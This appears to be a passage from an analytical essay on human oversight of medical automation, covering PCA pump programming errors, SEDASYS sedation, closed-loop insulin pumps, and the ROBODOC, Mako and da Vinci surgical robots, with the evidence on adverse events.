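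A low starting value is the most dangerous choice for concentration, even though it looks cautious. If a nurse accepts 0.1 mg/mL by mistake when the syringe contains 1 mg/mL, the patient gets ten times the ordered dose. With a 5 mg/mL syringe, the patient gets fifty times the ordered dose. The same mistake with a high starting value would make the doses too small, leaving the patient in pain but able to call for help.

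Defenders of the pump had argued that it made nurses actively decide, which ensured they looked at the concentration. Vicente replied that pressing a button proves nothing about what a person has looked at or thought about. He also argued that training could not fully compensate for poor design, because careful, well-educated people still make mistakes.

Anthony Andre, a human factors consultant, wrote a rebuttal at Abbott's request. In *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges* (2000), he argued that changing the first value would not solve the problem, because the nurse would still have to enter the correct concentration. Someone who could accept 0.1 by mistake could just as easily select 0.5 instead of 5.0. He thought nurses in the reported cases had probably transposed digits.

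Andre's second, stronger argument concerned nurses' habits. Abbott's factory configuration offered drugs and concentrations in sequence, with morphine at 1 mg/mL first and at 5 mg/mL second. Nurses with the stronger syringe had learned to reject the first option and accept the second. If Abbott reversed the order, nurses who did the same thing would select 1 mg/mL for a 5 mg/mL syringe and cause an overdose. Psychologists call it negative transfer when a practised response becomes the wrong one after a change. Andre predicted a "huge increase" in errors.

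He was right that a small change could be dangerous for experienced users, but his explanation of the earlier accidents is less convincing. He relied on two reports in which someone had entered a concentration ten times too low. The same error would occur if a nurse accepted a setting of 0.1 mg/mL when the syringe contained 1 mg/mL, so those reports are no better evidence for his explanation than for Vicente's.

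Charles McLeskey, a senior director at Abbott, replied for the company in *Abbott Addresses Medication Errors Through Advanced PCA Technology* (2000). He wrote that more than 22 million patients had used the pump safely, and that simple software fixes might increase errors. Abbott had instead started work on a new pump in 1996 and planned to introduce it in 2001. The new pump would read a bar code on Abbott's prefilled syringes and enter the drug and its concentration automatically.

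The bar code addressed the blind spot, and it avoided Andre's objection because nurses would no longer enter the concentration. It still depended on the label being correct, since a scanner reads what the manufacturer printed and does not measure the drug. McLeskey's answer was weakest on timing, because Abbott had recognised the need for a new design by 1996 and hospitals were still using the old one four years later.

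### Tests of a new interface

Vicente, his colleague Laura Lin and others had already tested a different solution. They watched people use the pump, analysed each programming step, and designed an interface with fewer steps and clearer labels. It made mistakes easier to correct and showed users where they were in the sequence. In the 1998 experiment, twelve student nurses each performed six programming tasks with a simulation of the old interface and six with a prototype of the new one. With the new interface, they worked faster, made fewer errors and found the work less demanding.

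*From Discovery to Design* (Cafazzo and St-Cyr, 2012) calls this one of the early demonstrations that human factors design could significantly improve a medical system. The result for speed is fairly solid, but the result for errors is weaker because it comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the new design being worse, would have given a probability of about 7 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff.

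A later experiment, which tested a redesign that cut the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12, provided a better answer to Andre. Vicente's *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety* reports that the participants were professional nurses who averaged more than five years with the old interface and had only half an hour with the new one, so any trouble from old habits should have appeared. The nurses made some concentration errors with the old design but none with the new one. The experiment did not test a simple reversal of the menu, however, so Andre could still have been right about that.

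The experiments show that a better interface would probably have prevented some errors, which is enough to justify the redesign. They don't show that training, staffing or the way a hospital stocks its drugs had no effect. Vicente concluded that negligence and incompetence did not cause the errors, reasoning that a redesign would not have helped if people were to blame. This goes a little too far, because an accident can have several causes, and removing any one of them may prevent it.

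### How many patients died?

In 2003, Vicente's group found reports of between five and eight patients who died from 1988 to 2000 after someone misprogrammed the Lifecare 4100 pump. The count was uncertain because some reports were anonymous and could have described the same patients. All the deaths involved the wrong drug concentration.

Since hospitals fail to report most adverse events, the researchers divided these counts by reporting rates from earlier studies, which ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 percent:

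- lowest estimate: 5 ÷ 0.077, or about 65 deaths
- highest estimate: 8 ÷ 0.012, or about 667 deaths

They then divided by Abbott's figure of 22 million patients, which gave a risk between about 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000.

The reporting rate accounts for more than a sixfold difference between the two estimates, and the count for less than a twofold difference. The rates came from studies of adverse events more generally, and hospitals may be more likely to report a death than a less serious injury. If so, the true number could be below 65. But the search covered mainly US reports, and hospitals in many other countries also used the pump. The estimate is too imprecise to support much more than the conclusion that the deaths were rare but probably more numerous than the reports.

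A later paper, *Reducing number entry errors*, gives the estimate as 65 to 667 deaths per year, although the original range covered twelve years.

Even at the highest estimated risk, a nurse who set up pumps for 50 patients a year for thirty years would have had only about a 4 percent chance of being involved in one of these deaths.

Less serious errors were more common. A search of two US reporting programmes found 5,377 records of PCA errors between September 1998 and August 2003, according to Drug Topics' *USP Drug Safety Review*.

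### Whether new pumps helped

The best evidence of improvement in ordinary care comes from three hospitals that treated 25,198 patients with PCA between 2002 and 2009. *Impact of a Comprehensive Safety Initiative on Patient-controlled Analgesia Errors* (2010) found 62 reported errors, of which 21 involved programming the pump, including 10 with the wrong concentration. About a third of the errors had a negative effect on the patient.

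In February 2006 the hospitals introduced new pumps, printed order forms, more education and a second person's check of the settings. The odds of any PCA error then fell to about 0.28 times their earlier level, and the odds of a programming error fell to about 0.05 times. According to the abstract, all the errors happened before the changes, but that can't be right if the first ratio is correct, because no later errors would mean odds of zero. The fall in programming errors is encouraging, but the study can't separate the effect of the pumps from that of the other changes, and it counted only errors that staff reported.

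Programmable pumps can still cause more trouble than simpler ones. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports device-related PCA errors in 0.19 percent of 82,698 child surgical patients, with the highest error rate in electronic programmable pumps. About 63 percent of the affected children had some adverse outcome, such as nausea, itching or too little pain relief. The comparison between pump types may not be fair, since hospitals could have given the more complicated pumps to sicker children.

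For other drugs, hospitals adopted "smart" pumps, which compare a nurse's settings with a library of dose limits. In one group of intensive care units, the library covered more than 50 drugs that nurses gave continuously, but it did not cover single large doses. Nurses could also bypass the library when programming the pump. A library check can catch a misplaced decimal point, but, like the PCA limit, it cannot detect that the bag contains something different from what the nurse selected.

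Some failures need a mechanical remedy. A cracked PCA cartridge can let in air, and the drug may then flow freely into the patient even when the motor is not moving. Doyle noted that some manufacturers fit a valve to prevent this. The valve works even if the software does not detect the leak.

In draft guidance in 2011, the FDA called for much stricter testing of devices with users before release, the kind of oversight that Vicente had asked for in 2000. Cafazzo and St-Cyr welcomed the guidance but criticised its focus on the final test, which comes after a manufacturer has made most of its design decisions.

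### SEDASYS and the closed loop for sedation

The Lifecare 4100 required the patient to press a button, but SEDASYS, a machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, could adjust a drug on its own during a procedure. It gave propofol, a sedative that acts within a minute or so, to patients having a camera examination of the bowel or stomach. A modest increase in dose can take a patient from relaxed to unconscious, and propofol has no antidote. If the patient stops breathing, someone must keep the airway open until the drug wears off.

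The clinician set the infusion rate. SEDASYS then tested whether the patient was still responsive by playing a request through an earpiece and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. If the patient did not respond, the machine reduced the propofol. It also monitored oxygen and breathing, and could reduce or stop the infusion if either showed signs of oversedation.

These automatic responses all gave the patient less drug. A false alarm would therefore probably leave the patient uncomfortable, which is much safer than leaving them unconscious. This made SEDASYS easier to defend than a closed loop that can also increase the dose. Because the purpose was to keep the patient responsive, the squeeze test also measured something closer to the real goal than Shneiderman's hypothetical pain machine could.

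Regulators took years to accept Sedasys, a computer-assisted propofol sedation system. An advisory panel recommended approval in May 2009, but the FDA rejected the application in 2010, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including too little safety data, limits in the machine's measurements of oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

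The anaesthesiologists' last objection was sound, even though they had a financial interest in the outcome because the machine would do some of their work. The squeeze test could detect that a patient had stopped responding, and the pump could cut the dose, but neither could clear a blocked airway, so people still had to perform the rescue.

The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013. The agency's 2013 approval summary limited it to minimal to moderate sedation during those two kinds of examination, in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available, though not in the room. Johnson & Johnson advertised faster recovery and lower risks from oversedation in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013).

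Further studies after approval addressed the rescue problem. Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*, a copy of FDA data, describes a planned study of 7,430 patients that would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to step in and how often staff had to help a patient breathe with a mask and bag. Another study would check whether staff responded adequately to the alarms. These measures were sensible because average recovery time is a poor measure of whether a clinic can handle the rare patient who stops breathing.

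The machine did have one recall in Class 1, the FDA's most serious category, in May 2015. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, which reproduces FDA records, attributes the recall to damage to the control unit's plastic after staff used disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions. This was another use error, but it involved cleaning the machine and was unrelated to its dosing decisions.

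Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016. Gapinski (2016) reported that the company denied any safety reason, and wrote that poor sales forecasts and the way insurers paid for sedation were probably both behind the decision. MIT Technology Review (2016) also described resistance from doctors and nurses. Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company as wanting to invest in businesses with more growth.

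The company's denial is self-interested, but reports of SEDASYS's withdrawal describe no series of injuries that would contradict it. The device's commercial failure is not evidence that it was unsafe. The failure also limited routine use, so there was little evidence on whether SEDASYS was safer than a nurse or an anaesthesiologist giving the same drug.

### Automated insulin delivery

A closed-loop insulin system has to work for months at home, with no clinician nearby. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin can lead over several hours to ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. Too much can cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death. Unlike SEDASYS, an insulin pump therefore has no dose change that is always safe.

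Automated insulin delivery works as a repeating loop:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level every few minutes.
2. The sensor sends the reading to a program in the pump or on a phone.
3. The program predicts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that is still acting from earlier doses.
4. The pump increases, reduces or suspends the insulin, and the next reading starts the process again.

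Delays make insulin dosing hard to automate. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood, and insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already given. Most systems are hybrids in which the user announces meals in advance, because a program that waited for glucose to rise would respond too late.

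Randomised trials have generally found that automated insulin pumps keep glucose in the target range for more of the day than pumps without automatic control. But the benefit depends on people keeping the automation on, and many users of early systems did not. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, required regular finger-prick blood tests to calibrate its sensor. The pump switched out of automatic mode when the sensor readings seemed unreliable or when it had been giving its maximum or minimum dose for too long. The user then had to respond to an alarm, often with another blood test and sometimes during the night.

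Each of those exits had a safety reason, since a pump should not keep dosing from a reading that may be wrong. Together they gave users the unrewarding job that Bainbridge described. Some people decided that managing their own insulin was less trouble, which shows that a safeguard that is too demanding can lead people to give up the whole system.

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* uses an imaginary insulin pump in intensive care to outline what a better handover would require. The pump predicts that it will soon be unable to control the patient's blood sugar and alerts a nurse in advance. The nurse can see the reason, the insulin already given and the pump's forecast. This would solve much of the problem Bainbridge described, in which a person must take over without knowing the current state of the process. Such a handover is harder to arrange at home, where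 the person taking over may be a sleeping teenager or a parent in another room.

The same guidance describes a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, who needs tighter control than usual. The pump has managed such patients successfully before but fails to detect the difference this time. In the example, the nurse notices because the pump provides an explanation of its decision and the nurse has learned how it can fail. The example describes how a design should work and does not test whether nurses would notice.

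The makers of the iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, tried to reduce the user's work by removing most of the settings. Users enter their body weight to start, and at meals they indicate whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more or less, instead of counting grams. The program adapts its insulin dosing to the user's glucose readings over time, and the user cannot order an extra correction dose through the pump.

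In the iLet's main randomised trial, which lasted 13 weeks, the device lowered average blood sugar compared with usual treatment. Because the trial tested the whole device, it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing settings and how much from automatic dosing. Separating the two effects would require comparing versions of the same pump with and without the settings.

### False low readings

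Every closed-loop device depends on its sensor. In 2025 Abbott issued a correction for some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors because they could give falsely low readings. Some people use FreeStyle sensors to decide their own doses and others use them with automatic pumps, and the same fault can affect each group differently.

Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL, well above the usual target range of 70 to 180, but the sensor reads 60. A person who manages their own insulin may respond to this dangerously low reading by eating sugar and delaying their next dose, both of which push the true level higher. If the sensor still reads low half an hour later, they may eat again.

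In an automatic system, the same reading causes the program to reduce or suspend insulin. The next false reading extends the suspension. The pump's maximum dose limit offers no protection, because the danger is too little insulin. The user may also act on the false reading by eating sugar when the alarm sounds. After several hours without enough insulin, ketoacidosis becomes a serious risk.

A falsely high glucose reading is usually dangerous sooner than a falsely low one, because the program may give insulin the body does not need. A limit on the dose can help, but it can't correct the reading. As with the wrong morphine concentration, the program may calculate correctly from a wrong input.

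A finger-prick test provides an independent measurement, much as the separate position sensor did on the repaired Therac-25. It helps only if the user has a reason to suspect the glucose sensor. Thirst or a reading that doesn't match how they feel may make them suspicious, but a sleeping person will notice neither. Requiring frequent blood tests would catch more faults but would also bring back the work that led people to stop using early systems.

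### Who benefits from fewer settings

The case for taking control away from the user is strongest for drug concentration, because a nurse who types it in is copying a fact about the syringe and makes no medical decision. Reading the concentration from a bar code removes a chance to make a fatal mistake without limiting the nurse's medical choices. The hospital results are consistent with this, although they came from several changes at once.

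Insulin settings are different because some of them reflect the user's judgment. A person who has managed diabetes for twenty years may know that an afternoon's cycling will lower their glucose overnight, or that a certain meal raises it late. Removing the option to give a correction dose prevents that person from using the pump to act on this knowledge. It also prevents a less experienced user from giving a second dose before the first has taken effect.

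Fewer settings therefore probably help people who find carbohydrate counting difficult, or whose doctors have little time to adjust a pump, more than people who already control their glucose well. They may even make control slightly worse for the second group. An average improvement across a trial could hide this, so trials should report results separately according to how well participants controlled their glucose at the start.

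The comparison is harder still for children and others who depend on a carer, because they already had limited control. The automation may replace a parent's overnight checks more than the child's own decisions. The parent gets more sleep, but a faulty sensor may then go unnoticed until morning.

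## Surgical robots moved by surgeons, 1992–2026

A surgical robot works with a surgeon beside it or at a console nearby, which should make human control easier than with an insulin pump that can run all night unwatched. How much control the surgeon has still depends on who moves the tool, and three early designs differed in this. ROBODOC milled a cavity in the thigh bone on its own, along a path set before the operation. Da Vinci reproduces the movements of the surgeon's hands. With Mako, the surgeon pushes the tool directly, and the robot arm resists when the tool is about to leave a planned region.

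### ROBODOC's preset path

Caetano da Rosa (2008), in *Operationsroboter*, describes how the engineer Russell Taylor and his team created ROBODOC by turning a factory assembly arm into a five-axis milling machine for hip replacement. They wanted a cavity so accurate that the stem of the artificial hip would fit without cement. Bone could then grow onto the stem, and the implant might last longer.

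Surgeons first put two metal pins into the patient's thigh bone and took a CT scan, which they used to plan the cavity for the implant. In the operating room, they fixed the leg in a rigid holder. The robot used the pins to locate the bone, then milled the cavity in about 20 minutes. The surgeons then drove in the implant and closed the wound. They could stop the robot, but they had made nearly all their decisions before it started.

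Clinical tests of ROBODOC began in the United States in 1992. The FDA had not approved it for sale, so its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, sold it abroad. An accident hospital in Frankfurt bought one in 1994 and advertised that there were "no robot-specific complications". German hospitals used the robot in about 10,000 operations over the next ten years.

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) ran the best test of that claim, randomly assigning 154 patients to have the same type of implant put in by ROBODOC or by hand. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeons had to finish by hand. The 61 completed robotic operations compare with the manual group as follows:

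| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the implant's stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the implant better, but its patients fared worse on complications that led to further surgery. Some hip scores were better in the robot group during the first year, but the difference had disappeared by two years.

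Leaving out the 13 abandoned cases weakens the comparison, because a randomised trial should count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. But even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the robot group's dislocation rate would still be 11 in 74, or 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for manual surgery.

In every repeat operation on a patient first treated with the robot, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues thought that muscle damage explained the dislocations. The CT plan dealt with the shape of the bone, so a cut that followed it perfectly could still harm the surrounding muscle.

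*No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* did not find this damage when it used cameras to compare the walking of 25 patients who had robotic surgery with that of 25 who had conventional surgery. It raised the possibility that the rigid leg holder strains the hip muscles, but found no significant difference in the relevant hip movement. Neither group walked normally after six months. I give this study less weight than the trial because a study of its size could easily miss a moderate difference, and it did not count dislocations in a large group. Still, it suggests that the damage may have depended on how a hospital positioned the leg and reached the bone.

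### The German disputes

Erna-Maria Götz chose an operation with ROBODOC in 1997 after seeing the robot on television. The operation left her with permanent muscle wasting and a limp that cut her walking capacity by 80 percent, and her surgeon refused to meet her. In January 2003 she founded a patients' group that wanted the robots switched off. *Der Spiegel* ran a critical article the same month. The medical service of the German health insurers called ROBODOC an "experimental method" in April 2004, the national device regulator published criticism in May, and hospitals then stopped using the robots.

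By 2008 nearly 200 legal proceedings were under way, according to Caetano da Rosa, and some patients had settled for five-figure sums. A lawsuit in California failed because the court said that German courts should deal with German patients, doctors and hospitals.

Individual patients struggled to prove that the robot had hurt them. In *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®* (2005), the insurers' medical service reviewed 44 cases alongside its evidence report. It judged the benefit unproven and saw signs of more complications, but found no pattern of injury specific to the robot. Surgeons also damage nerves and muscles when they replace hips by hand, so a trial may reveal excess injuries that can't be identified in any one patient.

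Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered patient consent in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). The patient had a ROBODOC operation in September 1995 that lasted five and a half hours. The implant went in exactly as planned, but she suffered nerve damage that affected her leg and foot. The court did not consider the choice of ROBODOC malpractice, but it held that doctors who offer a new method must tell the patient unmistakably that it may carry unknown risks, and that her doctors had not done so.

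She still lost. Her doctors had warned her about nerve damage from ordinary hip surgery, and the court reasoned that she had therefore accepted the risk of that injury. The ruling gave future patients more say over whether to be among a machine's early cases, but it did not help patients if the machine caused an injury already known from ordinary surgery.

The FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement in 2008, and bone-milling robots remain on sale.

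### Mako and protected zones

Mako, a robot for hip and knee replacement, still uses a plan made before surgery but returns the cutting to the surgeon. The surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan, then attaches trackers to the patient's bones so that a camera can follow them during surgery. The surgeon touches points on the bone with a probe so that the software can match the scan to the real bone, then moves a saw, burr or reamer mounted on the robot arm. The arm moves easily inside the planned region, and its motors push back at the boundary to protect everything beyond it.

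Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture. *Microsurgery Robots*, a review of machines for very fine surgery, groups virtual fixtures with tremor filtering and motion scaling as ways to improve the surgeon's control. It also notes that when surgeon and robot hold an instrument together, the stiffness of the robot's arm damps the surgeon's hand tremor.

Compared with ROBODOC, this arrangement lets the surgeon slow down, change the order of the cuts or stop at any moment by doing nothing. The limit applies only where the surgeon has already decided not to cut. But the boundary depends on an accurate match between scan and bone. If someone knocks a tracker, the software may put the boundary in the wrong place, and the arm will resist correct cuts and permit wrong ones. A wrong drug concentration defeated the limits on pain pumps in much the same way. Surgeons therefore need to check the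 match against the bone before they trust the arm.

When robots for hip replacement go wrong, the usual problem appears to be a breakdown. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 adverse events in reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021, and 304 of them were hardware failures during surgery. A surgeon who uses such a robot therefore still needs to be able to replace a hip without it.

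### How da Vinci reproduces hand movements

Early work on the technology behind da Vinci was meant to let surgeons operate on distant battlefields. Intuitive Surgical was founded in 1995 to find a civilian market for it. The company launched da Vinci in 1999 and won FDA clearance for general keyhole surgery in 2000, according to Today's Medical Developments.

In keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, surgeons work through small cuts with long instruments and a camera. A surgeon using the da Vinci robot sits at a console, sees the inside of the body in three dimensions and moves two hand controllers. A computer alters these movements in several ways before the instruments carry them out.

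Motion scaling makes the instruments move less than the surgeon's hands. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* gives a maximum ratio of 5 to 1, at which a 5 cm hand movement moves the instrument tip 1 cm. The robot also filters out hand movements faster than 6 cycles a second. Because tremor is faster than most deliberate movement, the filter can remove much of the tremor without losing the movements the surgeon intends.

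Scaling also shrinks tremor. *Microsurgery Robots* cites a typical tremor of about 182 micrometres, roughly a fifth of a millimetre, when surgeons hold instruments by hand. Scaling at 5 to 1 reduces this to about 36 micrometres before any filtering. The most delicate microsurgery needs accuracy of up to 25 micrometres, so scaling alone would not be enough.

Fine scaling requires large hand movements. At a ratio of 5 to 1, the surgeon's hand would have to travel 50 cm to move an instrument 10 cm, which is farther than the console allows. Surgeons therefore use a clutch, a pedal that keeps the instruments still while they bring the hand controllers back to a comfortable position, much as a person lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* notes that frequent clutching can tire surgeons physically and mentally, and that scaling which adapts during the operation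 reduces the need for it.

The console also has a head sensor. By default, the robot won't follow the hand controllers unless the surgeon's head is against the viewer, according to the documentation of the dVRK, a research kit that university laboratories build from da Vinci parts. This interlock stops the instruments from moving if a surgeon turns to talk to a nurse with both hands still on the controls. The sensor detects only the presence of a head, so the instruments can still move when the surgeon is looking at the wrong part of the picture.

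### Faults in the middle of an operation

Da Vinci monitors itself and stops when it detects a serious fault. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes two kinds of fault. With a recoverable fault, a light on the arm turns yellow, an alarm sounds, and staff follow instructions on the screen before carrying on. With a non-recoverable fault, the light turns red, and staff must record the error number and restart the system. If restarting does not help, they remove the robot and finish the operation by ordinary keyhole surgery or through a larger cut.

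Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot can do with a blade inside a patient, but it can be unsafe if an instrument is gripping a blood vessel. In its manual, Intuitive Surgical assumes that staff will remove the instruments before a restart, and tells them to watch the arm closely for movement if they cannot. The surgeon also loses the picture at the console while the system restarts.

Taking over therefore depends on the people at the bedside. They have to know how to free an instrument from tissue, and someone must be able to complete the operation without a robot. A surgeon who trained mainly at the console may lose the ability to operate without one, which is the problem Bainbridge saw in control rooms. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends that the whole team agree in advance when to stop troubleshooting and convert, and rehearse the conversion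 together.

### The loss of touch

A surgeon's fingers can feel a pulse in a hidden artery or a hard lump in soft tissue. Long keyhole instruments transmit much less of this feeling, although the surgeon still feels some resistance when pulling. For most of its history, the da Vinci robot transmitted almost none, because no mechanical link joined the surgeon's hands to the instruments. Surgeons learned to judge force by eye, from the way tissue stretched or turned pale. This works less well with fine thread, which may snap with little visible warning.

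*Technical review of the da Vinci surgical telemanipulator* (Freschi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2013) named the lack of touch as one of the robot's two major limitations, along with collisions between its arms, and reported a low malfunction rate. Many surgeons have had excellent results without touch, so practice can partly make up for its absence, and nobody has shown that operating without it is unsafe in general.

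The FDA cleared the da Vinci 5 in March 2024, and European approval followed in July 2025. The robot restores part of the surgeon's sense of touch through force feedback. Special instruments measure how hard they push or pull on tissue, and motors in the hand controllers let the surgeon feel that force. Force feedback does not restore the feel of texture, warmth or a pulse.

Intuitive says that surgeons using force feedback put up to 43 percent less force on tissue in preclinical tests. That figure is the most favourable result, and gentler handling in a test may not mean fewer injuries in patients. Showing a reduction in injuries would take a large comparison, because serious injuries are uncommon. The case for force feedback is still reasonable, because it gives surgeons information without taking any decisions away from them.

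### Fourteen years of reports

The most thorough count of what has gone wrong is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25. They wrote software that searched more than 2.9 million records in the FDA's database to find those about robotic surgery, removed duplicates, and extracted the type of operation, the fault and the response from free-text descriptions. People then checked the results.

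"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery" counted 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Deaths and injuries together stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onward, or roughly one in 1,200. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of operations rose about tenfold. Press coverage and a 2012 change in the manufacturer's reporting practices probably explain part of the difference.

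The main types of malfunction, which can overlap within a report, had quite different consequences:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
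| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors, which are faults that the robot's own safety checks caught, ended the robotic part of the operation in 62 percent of cases and involved an injury in 4 percent. Sparks and damaged covers almost never ended it, but 17 percent of those reports involved an injury, often a burn. Reporting habits may account for some of the difference. We would also expect a difference if the safety checks worked, because a fault that stops the robot delays the operation, while leaking current can burn tissue before anyone sees it.

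Some reports of "unintended operation" described movements that the surgeon had not commanded, but the category also covers instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that would not open or close. The paper's abstract gives the category's share of reports as 8.6 percent, while its results section gives 10.1 percent. Later reviews have repeated the lower figure.

Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with about 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Injury rates differed far less, at 91 and 72 per 100,000, and the difference could be due to chance. Surgeons in the first group abandoned the robot about three times as often.

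Operations near the heart are more dangerous by any method, and surgeons in those fields had less practice with the robot, so the ninefold difference in death rates can't be attributed to the robot alone. The researchers also had to estimate the number of these operations from what remained after subtracting the other specialties from the total. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* quotes a twofold difference in "adverse event rates" from the same paper, but that figure counts switches to non-robotic surgery, which may have been good decisions.

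For reports up to 2012, the researchers read the accounts of deaths and injuries themselves. Half of the 86 deaths were attributed to the ordinary risks of surgery, and nearly a third had too little information to determine a cause. Of 410 injuries, 62 percent involved a malfunction and only 7 percent a mistake by staff. The true share of staff mistakes is probably higher, because the database is meant for device problems and staff have little reason to report their own errors to it.

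In one report, several causes combined to injure a patient. An electronic part failed, and the robot stopped with a non-recoverable error. The surgeon continued with someone holding the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, and the gas that kept the patient's body cavity open escaped. Better hardware, better training or an earlier decision to convert might each have prevented the injury.

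These rates are minimums. Hospitals that published their own experience reported malfunctions in about 3 percent of robotic operations on average, about six times the rate in the FDA's data. The FDA reports also cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than the alternatives, because nobody collected matching reports for operations without a robot.

### Newer data and the argument about training

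Later studies of the database have mostly looked at narrower questions. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) studied robotic staplers, which seal and cut tissue. They found 31 complications since 2014 that reporters attributed to the staplers and that needed at least drug treatment. *When seconds matter* describes fragments of broken instruments that nobody noticed until a scan after the operation, and advises staff to inspect each instrument's jaws whenever they exchange it.

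A robot can also work faultlessly in an operation that is wrong for the patient. Intuitive's *Important safety information* states that the evidence for the safety and effectiveness of its da Vinci X and Xi did not include cancer outcomes such as overall survival. The FDA gave a similar warning in 2019. Adverse-event reports are poorly suited to finding such harm, because a cancer that returns three years later does not look like a device problem.

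The disputes over training are about who must make sure a surgeon is ready. The FDA regulates the robot but leaves hospitals to decide who may use it. Manufacturers train surgeons on their own machines, but they also want to sell more of them, and a hospital that has spent a large sum on a robot wants it used. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that inexperience with emergencies, unfamiliarity with particular features and poor troubleshooting were among the factors that contributed to serious events.

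The best-known lawsuit is *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*. In 2008 a surgeon using the da Vinci robot unsupervised for the first time, after two supervised operations, removed Fred Taylor's prostate. Taylor was severely obese, which made him a poor candidate for an early case, and he suffered serious complications. Intuitive argued that it had warned the surgeon. In 2017 the Washington State Supreme Court held that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided who could operate it.

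That seems right for safety, because an inexperienced surgeon is a poor judge of his own readiness, and a hospital can require supervision or simulator practice before he starts. The decision did not settle how many supervised operations are enough. The number probably varies with the procedure and the surgeon's earlier experience, so a single national minimum is hard to defend, but some minimum is still needed.

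### High or low automation?

Yang and colleagues classify teleoperated robots as Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Shneiderman uses surgical robots as an example of high automation combined with high human control. Distinguishing automation of movement from automation of decisions resolves most of this disagreement.

| | Who decides where to cut | Who moves the tool | What the computer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
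| ROBODOC | The surgeon, before the operation | The robot | Follows the planned path |
| Mako | The surgeon, before and during the operation | The surgeon | Pushes back at the boundary |
| Da Vinci | The surgeon, throughout | The robot, following the surgeon's hands | Scales and filters movement, and coordinates the joints |

Da Vinci automates a great deal of movement but very little decision-making. Today's Medical Developments counts 39 motor-driven axes on the system, and no surgeon could adjust them one by one while sewing.

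Surgeons using ROBODOC also chose where to cut, but they did so before the operation and had much less opportunity to revise the choice once they could see the patient's muscle. The timing of a decision can matter as much as who makes it. Robots that use sensor data to choose their own movements during surgery raise a further problem, because no person has approved the path.

### Humanoid robots on pigs, July 2026

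In July 2026 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a surgeon had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using a humanoid robot (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). The surgeon controlled the robot remotely throughout, wearing a video headset and using two hand controllers and a foot pedal. The robot, a Unitree G1, held ordinary keyhole instruments in adapted hands.

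The hope is that a small general-purpose robot could work where a surgical robot is too big or too expensive, although it was not designed for surgery. A keyhole instrument has to pivot where it passes through the body wall, or it will strain the wound. Conventional surgical robots hold this pivot point mechanically. The humanoid estimated the point's position from markers visible to its head camera, and software kept the instrument turning about it. Software therefore enforced a constraint that hardware had enforced before, much as in AECL's Therac-25, although here a surgeon was watching the instrument move.

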